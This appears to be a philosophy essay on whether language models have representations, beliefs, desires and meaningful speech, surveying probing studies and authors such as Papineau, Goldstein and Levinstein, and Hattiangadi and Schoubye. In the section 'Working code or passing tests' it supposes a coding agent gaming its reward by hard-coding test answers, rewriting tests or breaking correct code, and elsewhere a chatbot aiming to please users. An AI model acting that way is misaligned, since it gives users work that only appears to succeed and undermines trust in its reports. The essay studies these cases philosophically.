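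Finding false states that occur without interference would be more convincing. When a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it might have a state for Sydney from the start, or a state for Canberra that later processing overrides. The mistake lies in the state only in the first case. Researchers can now distinguish the two by reading the middle layers and then exchanging one city for the other. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* mentions evidence that a model's vectors carry information about whether its answer is true, mostly at the words that give the exact answer. This suggests some wrong answers are not due to missing information.

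Othello may be the best place to look for false states that nobody put into a network, because there is no dispute about which squares a state gets wrong. Li and colleagues also trained a network on records of championship games, and it chose illegal moves about 5 per cent of the time. Suppose a probe showed that the network's internal board was wrong on just the squares that made those moves legal on that board, and that correcting those squares led to legal moves. False states would then have caused the network's mistakes.

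## Whether language models have beliefs, desires and meaningful speech

If researchers found false states of this kind in an Othello network, they would have good evidence that its states have content. But few people would conclude that the network *believed* a disc was black. Beliefs work together with desires to produce actions, and a state can have content without doing that.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein make the same distinction. They conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but that nobody yet knows whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Much of their evidence for representations comes from probes and interventions. They also cite an experiment by Shai and colleagues (2024) that seems closer to belief because it concerns degrees of confidence.

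For example, say a hidden coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads, and we see only the results of the tosses. After one head, the probability that it has two heads is 2/3. After two heads it is 4/5, and after a single tail it is 0. To predict the next toss well, we have to keep track of this probability. Shai and colleagues trained networks on the output of more complicated hidden processes and found that the networks' vectors recorded the probabilities of the hidden states.

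Goldstein and Levinstein use this result against people who say that text gives a model no access to the world. They argue that a capable enough reader could form hypotheses about whatever produced the text, as scientists do about things too small to see. They admit there is little direct evidence that language models do this.

To answer the suspicion that models only memorize, they cite a network that Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained to add as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. At first it got every training example right but did badly on new ones. After much more training it developed a general method, which treats numbers as positions on a circle, and got the new ones right too. So networks can do more than memorize. But having a general method for adding isn't enough to show that a network has beliefs, since a pocket calculator has one too and nobody thinks it has beliefs.

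### Several cues and several uses

Sterelny proposed his conditions for animals, so applying them to language models goes beyond what he claimed. One condition is that a belief-like state responds to several cues for the same thing. Goldstein and Levinstein describe 2025 work by Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues, who traced how internal features affected one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The same core features became active for a concept whether it was expressed in English, French or Chinese. A model can also recognize that a text is about spiders from a mention of spinning webs, so it doesn't depend on any one word.

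However, extra cues help against deception only if one can be wrong while another is right, as with an egg's size and colour. If a user tells a chatbot that it is raining in Leeds and that everyone there has an umbrella up, both cues come from the user, so if one is a lie, the other probably is too. The model tracks what the user's text is about much more robustly than it tracks the weather.

An agent that works on software (a language model that can use tools, such as a program for editing files) is better placed to check what it reads. If a programmer has written in a comment that a function sorts a list, the agent can also read the function and run it. If the output isn't sorted, the agent can discover that the comment is out of date.

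Another of Sterelny's conditions is that the state isn't tied to any one action. The swaps of "France" for "China" changed a model's answers to several questions, which is some evidence that models meet this condition. By contrast, when Haiku wrote verse, features for possible rhyming words became active before it started a line, and the line then led up to one of them. Such a state affects many words, but it seems more like a plan than a belief because it has a definite outcome, the word at the end of the line.

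Goldstein and Levinstein mention Lin and colleagues' (2024) suggestion that Othello-GPT chooses moves by thousands of separate rules of thumb, and they think this may make it less like a mind. On Sterelny's account, this seems to be only a limited problem. If all the rules use the same internal board, the board is still one state with many uses, however crude the rules are. But the network would be more like a huge collection of cockroach reflexes if each rule had its own cue and response.

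The facts stored in a model's weights may be less flexible. Berglund and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". A model might name the composer of an obscure opera when given the title, but not the opera when given the composer. This resembles Papineau's rat, which could use its knowledge of the lever only to press it. The model could have a decoupled state for the opera under discussion, while its knowledge of who composed it is only a tendency to continue text in one direction.

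The weights also stay fixed while people use the model. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a state is a belief only if the believer can change it in response to strong evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can adapt to new information during a conversation. They allow that, if Helton is right, only the temporary activations might count as beliefs, not the facts in the weights.

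### One action or many

A vervet's hiding and its getting ready to fight are different actions. It is less clear whether a language model has different responses, because it only produces probabilities for the next fragment of text. This could count as one response with many variations, as a frog can snap to the left or the right. But people act on the world only by moving their muscles, and we don't conclude that they can do only one thing.

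Goldstein and Levinstein argue that text offers a rich enough range of actions. They imagine a person who acts only through text, and see no reason she couldn't have beliefs and desires. The example is persuasive, but partly because such a person would use text to get things. She might order dinner or end a friendship by typing. A chatbot's sentences also have effects, mostly through the people who read them, but these effects played no part in pre-training. When a model controls tools, its text can run a program or delete a file, and it receives the results as new input.

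Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, points out that if a person produced the kind of text a language model produces, we would assume she wanted to give a cooperative response and believed her words expressed one. He asks which intentional actions, if any, a model performs, and which beliefs and desires could motivate them.

Papineau's test for decoupling has the advantage that we only need to find one state that serves different desires, rather than count actions. Suppose a model uses its state for Canberra to answer a tourist correctly, and also to avoid the right answer when writing false options for a quiz. It would pass the test if something inside it functioned as two different desires.

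### What a model could want

On Papineau's theory, we have to know what a system's desires are for before we can work out what its beliefs are about. The obvious purpose of a model trained only to predict text is to predict text. But the error that training reduces is not a state of the model, just as reproductive success is not a state of a bird's brain, and a bird can want a worm without wanting descendants.

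A more promising candidate is a state that reflects what the writer of a passage wants. In a hotel advertisement, this state might combine with one about the hotel's location to produce "a short ride from the sea". In a complaint, the same state about the location might lead to "miles from the beach".

Training preserved this state because it helped match the text of advertisements, whether or not anybody booked a room. So although the state looks like what Papineau's test requires, it doesn't have the function of getting rooms booked. It seems to represent somebody else's desire, like a novelist's idea of what her villain wants.

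When engineers tune a model on people's ratings, training also depends on whether people approve. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the possibility that a chatbot has a stable goal of pleasing the user. If it does, Papineau's theory might seem to imply that all its beliefs are about what pleases people, because pleasing them is what counts as success.

But a greengrocer who wants only money still has beliefs about apples. She makes money by combining the belief that these apples are ripe with the belief that customers pay more for ripe ones. Similarly, a chatbot could combine a state corresponding to Canberra being the capital with one corresponding to this user wanting the truth. Success would depend on both, so Papineau could interpret the two states together and conclude that one is about Canberra.

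This works only if the model has two separate states, one for what the user wants and one for Canberra. If training has just linked the question to the answer that raters like, we have no reason to interpret the link as anything more than "this answer will please". Researchers could test for two states by changing the one for what the user wants and checking whether the one for Canberra then contributed to a different answer.

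### Working code or passing tests

Engineers also train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks. Suppose an agent has to repair a function that should return the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle number when the list is in order, or the average of the middle two if the list has an even length. After each edit, a program runs three tests, and the agent gets a reward if all three pass. The agent keeps editing until an internal state, which we can call *done*, makes it stop.

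The agent could earn the reward by repairing the function, by writing one that recognizes the three test lists and returns the expected answers, or by rewriting the tests so that anything passes.

If the tests in the agent's history were so thorough that only working code ever passed, then working code and passing tests always occurred together, as the flowers and the quiet might have in Papineau's park. His rule of choosing the most immediate result in a series gives some reason to say that the agent wants working code, because the tests pass as a result of the code working.

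Now suppose that in 50 of its 1,000 training tasks the agent was rewarded for a shortcut, and that in another 20 it repaired the code correctly but received no reward because a faulty test rejected the repair. Its goal-state then survived because it led to passing tests, much as the small bird's alarm survived because of the hawks. On Papineau's theory, which goal the agent has determines when *done* is true.

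| Situation | The goal is working code | The goal is passing tests |
|---|---|---|
| The function is right for every list, and the tests pass | True | True |
| It is right only for lists of odd length, and the tests use no others | False | True |
| It is right for every list, but one test expects a wrong answer | True | False |

In the middle row, the agent has made a mistake if it wants working code, but has succeeded if it wants the tests to pass, even though the result may not be what its user wanted.

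Some of the agent's states can be about the same thing whether its goal is to write working code or to pass the tests. Suppose one state carries the information that a list is in order before the agent looks for the middle number. This information helps with either goal and would be just as useful in repairing a different function, so the state can be about the list in each case. The goal matters most for states like *done*, which are about whether the agent has reached it.

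Selection can also act on an agent in more than one way. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, notes that "proper function" is ambiguous for language models, because engineers train them with a particular objective but people also select them for their capabilities. If customers abandon agents whose code breaks, the market selects for working code, even though each training run selects for passing tests. As with the frog's signal, the agent's goal-state may have different functions relative to different systems.

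Papineau's other test for desires, which is based on what a creature pursues for its own sake, may be easier to apply. A coding agent might discover that one of the tests for its code expects a wrong answer. The agent seems to want working code if it leaves the correct function alone and reports the faulty test, but it seems to want to pass the test if it breaks the function to do so.

Goldstein and Levinstein raise a different doubt about agents' desires. The user sets an agent's goals, so the agent's apparent desires seem parasitic on the user's instructions. But an employee's aim of finishing a report by Friday may also come from somebody else. On a theory like Papineau's, a goal that a user set this morning could get its function from a mechanism for adopting goals, if training had favoured that mechanism, just as a new speedometer reading gets its function from the speedometer.

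An agent has what Sterelny calls preferences only if it also represents its goals, ranks them and can learn new ones. Coding agents often write out a plan and then follow it, and they take on new goals when users supply them. Whether they rank their goals is much less clear. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that pre-training, fine-tuning, the operator's standing instructions and the user's requests all influence an agent, with no single order of priority. They cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current training methods create shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, rather than a real ability to deliberate about competing norms.

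Such an agent would resemble an animal with several drives more than one with preferences. But Sterelny thinks drives and other simple processes control much of what people do, so an agent with a mix of separate motives could still have preferences.

### Whether the attitudes last

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. Murray Shanahan and others have observed that slightly rewording a question can make a chatbot behave very differently. Agents also often begin each session with no memory of the last.

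Experiments with games give mixed evidence. In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer suggests how to divide some money, and if the receiver refuses the offer, neither gets anything. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more after playing the receiver. ChatGPT-4's offers didn't change, but as the receiver it asked for a smaller share after playing the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests that models can take account of other players. It could equally suggest that a model's preferences shift with whatever came earlier in the text, which is the kind of instability that worries Goldstein and Levinstein.

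One of their two replies is that each conversation may produce a separate agent, so today's agent could want to win at chess even though yesterday's wanted to write a poem. Papineau could accept this, because even a short-lived agent's states could get their functions from the model's training. But this reply wouldn't help if the preferences changed within a conversation.

The other reply is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the variation, in which case the model's beliefs would be stable and only its statements would change. But almost any answer could be an attempt to please somebody, so this reply needs evidence from inside the model. Suppose researchers ask for the capital of Australia in 100 different ways, some of which hint that the user expects "Sydney", and the model answers "Canberra" 70 times. If the internal state for Canberra is active in 95 cases,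 the model's belief may be steadier than its answers. If the state is active only in the 70 cases where the model answers "Canberra", the belief itself seems to change with the wording.

Even if a state for Canberra is active, the model might only be considering Canberra as an answer. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model with beliefs may need to mark certain claims as true and use these marks to determine its output. Two 2023 studies, by Burns and colleagues and by Azaria and Mitchell, reported that models internally distinguish truth from falsehood. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have argued that these studies are flawed, and consider the evidence for beliefs inconclusive.

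Interpretationists such as Dennett attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so best explains its behaviour, but a language model's behaviour may vary from prompt to prompt. Philosophers who identify beliefs with inner states can hope for better evidence, since researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

### What a speaker has to intend

Whether a model's words mean anything is a separate question from whether it has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who knows no French but reads French sentences aloud phonetically. She has beliefs, but it isn't clear that her sentences mean anything when she says them. A model might instead produce meaningful sentences without having beliefs.

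In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't have them.

Their main example is Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she means the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge her statement false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though nobody around her interpreted it that way.

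Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to words that aren't obviously ambiguous. Any set of sounds or marks could belong to indefinitely many possible languages, and a speaker has to be following the conventions of one of them. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English. Speakers needn't think about this consciously. On their account, a speaker implicitly intends to communicate something if her thought of it explains what she says.

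They give several reasons why models can't have such intentions. Before a model processes "bat", a program converts the word into the same number whether the text is about animals or cricket. Training rewards the model only for predicting fragments of text, so at most it intends to predict the next one. Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, and may give inconsistent answers to the same question. Sita may also choose between different ways of expressing a belief, but they all express the same one.

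The point about "bat" holds only when a model starts processing a sentence. Grindrod explains that current language models, unlike Word2Vec, repeatedly adjust a word's vector based on the words around it. After a few layers, "bat" can have a different vector in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. The claim that models can intend only to predict text also seems hasty, because it assumes that the goal of training is the model's own goal.

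Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition of an implicit intention may help their opponents. In the experiment on spiders' legs, an internal state explained why the model answered "8". If that state represented spiders, the model had something close to what the definition requires. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that vectors, like marks on paper, could be interpreted in endless ways, and that similar networks process proteins and brain scans. But nerve cells process smells as well as sounds, and some of them still represent sounds. So their second premise depends on what a model's internal states represent, which is disputed.

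Hattiangadi and Schoubye think readers can still interpret chatbots' answers. If an ant crawling in the sand left a trail shaped like Sita's sentence, a passer-by could read it as English while knowing that the ant had asserted nothing. They call this "ersatz meaning", and think readers give it to chatbots' answers too. When someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the answer mentions bats, she assumes that "bat" means the animal, because that is the interpretation she is likely to learn something from.

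### Inheriting a language

Grindrod thinks a model's words can be meaningful in a fuller sense, because the model uses a language that people have already made meaningful. He starts from Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans called people producers if they have met the bearer of a name and so can add information to the practice of using it. Consumers rely on information that producers passed on, as everyone who talks about Aristotle by name does today. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers too. They have absorbed a great deal of information about Aristotle, but unlike people they can never be producers.

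Evans himself thought a speaker must intend to take part in the practice, which would bring back Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection. Grindrod drops this requirement. To deal with ambiguous words, he mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events can settle what a word referred to. For example, if the conversation after Sita's remark had been about cricket, she might have been talking about a cricket bat all along. The proposal suits chatbots, but it conflicts with the judgement that Sita said something false.

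Grindrod also models his account on Millikan's, which explains the meaning of words by their history of reproduction. People keep using a word because its use has benefited both speakers and hearers. The function of statements is to give hearers true beliefs, and a particular statement can have this function even if it fails to perform it or the speaker has no relevant mental state. Earlier uses of "bat" help explain why a chatbot writes the word, but they don't explain the shape of the ant's trail, so the trail isn't part of this history.

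They would also help explain the output of a far simpler program that chose each word only from the word before it. Grindrod doesn't want to count that program as a meaningful user of language. He suggests that a language model has picked up the reasons people use a word, whereas the simple program has picked up only which words follow which. This seems a difference of degree, and he accepts that the history of a word affects a model's output very differently from a person's.

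Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that speakers don't inherit a word's reference automatically. Kripke pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. They conclude that a speaker who borrows a word must intend, at least implicitly, to keep its old reference. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who hold a view like Grindrod's, reply that any such intention must be very undemanding and that they know of no clear argument that models lack it.

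*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication but maintains that the model's outputs can be true or false. Its subtitle appeals to "design intention". Engineers don't choose a chatbot's sentences one by one, as a council chooses its road signs, so the relevant intention would presumably be a general one, that the machine should produce sentences of English or some other language.

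A photocopy of a book keeps the book's meaning, though the copier intends nothing. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine the idea that a model's text is meaningful in a similarly derivative way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a copier preserves meaning only because it hardly changes the text. They imagine a community whose sentences look exactly like English but mean something else. A model trained on that community's texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so meaning seems to make no difference to what the model produces. Grindrod can accept this. On his view, the two models' words would still have different meanings because of their different histories.

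New names are harder for him to explain. Suppose you discover a beetle and ask a chatbot to name it, and it invents a word and then uses it. Nobody has used the word before, so it has no earlier meaning to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem, and point out that interpretationists have a simple solution. On the interpretationist view, if an intention to refer to your beetle best explains the model's behaviour, then the model has that intention. Lederman and Mahowald stress that this requires neither consciousness nor intelligence. Another possibility is that *you* gave the name its reference when you accepted it.

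### Five positions and several disputes

Søgaard sorts the positions in the debate by distinguishing two kinds of meaning. Inferential meaning consists in relations among expressions, such as "buying a car" implying "buying a vehicle". Referential meaning connects expressions with the world. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, for example, think that language models have inferential but not referential meaning.

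| Position | Inferential meaning | Referential meaning | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only syntax | No | No | Searle, Bender and Koller |
| Only inference | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| Reference by structure | Yes | Yes, because internal states are arranged like things in the world | Søgaard in earlier work |
| Reference by communication | Yes | Yes, because of links with other speakers | Mandelkern and Linzen |
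| Reference for chatbots only | Yes | Yes, but only after training on feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière in 2023 |

Søgaard suspects that the first two positions differ mainly in what they call syntax. Hattiangadi and Schoubye show that the difference can be real. They accept, for the sake of argument, that a person can mean "and" by following the right rules of inference. But a component in an electrical panel that switches on only when both its inputs are on has the same structure, and it doesn't mean "and". They think the rules give "and" a meaning only if the sentences it joins already have meanings.

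Some theories hold that structure makes a word or state refer, while others hold that communication does. Søgaard argues against pure communication theories by imagining two models with the same training data but different random starting weights. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one relies on the word "slams" and the other on the name "Benny". The first seems to understand the sentence better, even though both models have the same links with other speakers.

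This is a good objection to explaining *understanding* by such links alone. It seems weaker when applied to reference, since a student who is wrong about nearly everything Aristotle did can still refer to him. Søgaard uses "semantics" to cover meaningful words, internal states with content, and the understanding of words. A theory may be right about one of these without explaining the others.

He rejects the view that only chatbots refer, because an original model and an identical copy could then differ in what they understand. As we have seen, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a consequence very like this. (The table's last row no longer describes their whole view, since they now allow that prediction alone can sometimes be enough.)

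Søgaard himself explains reference by both structure and communication, in models before and after feedback. He thinks colour words may get their reference mainly from an internal arrangement that matches the colours, and proper names mainly from other speakers. Devitt similarly expects different concepts to need different explanations. A model could refer in both ways and still have no beliefs by Papineau's standard, because neither way of referring gives it desires.
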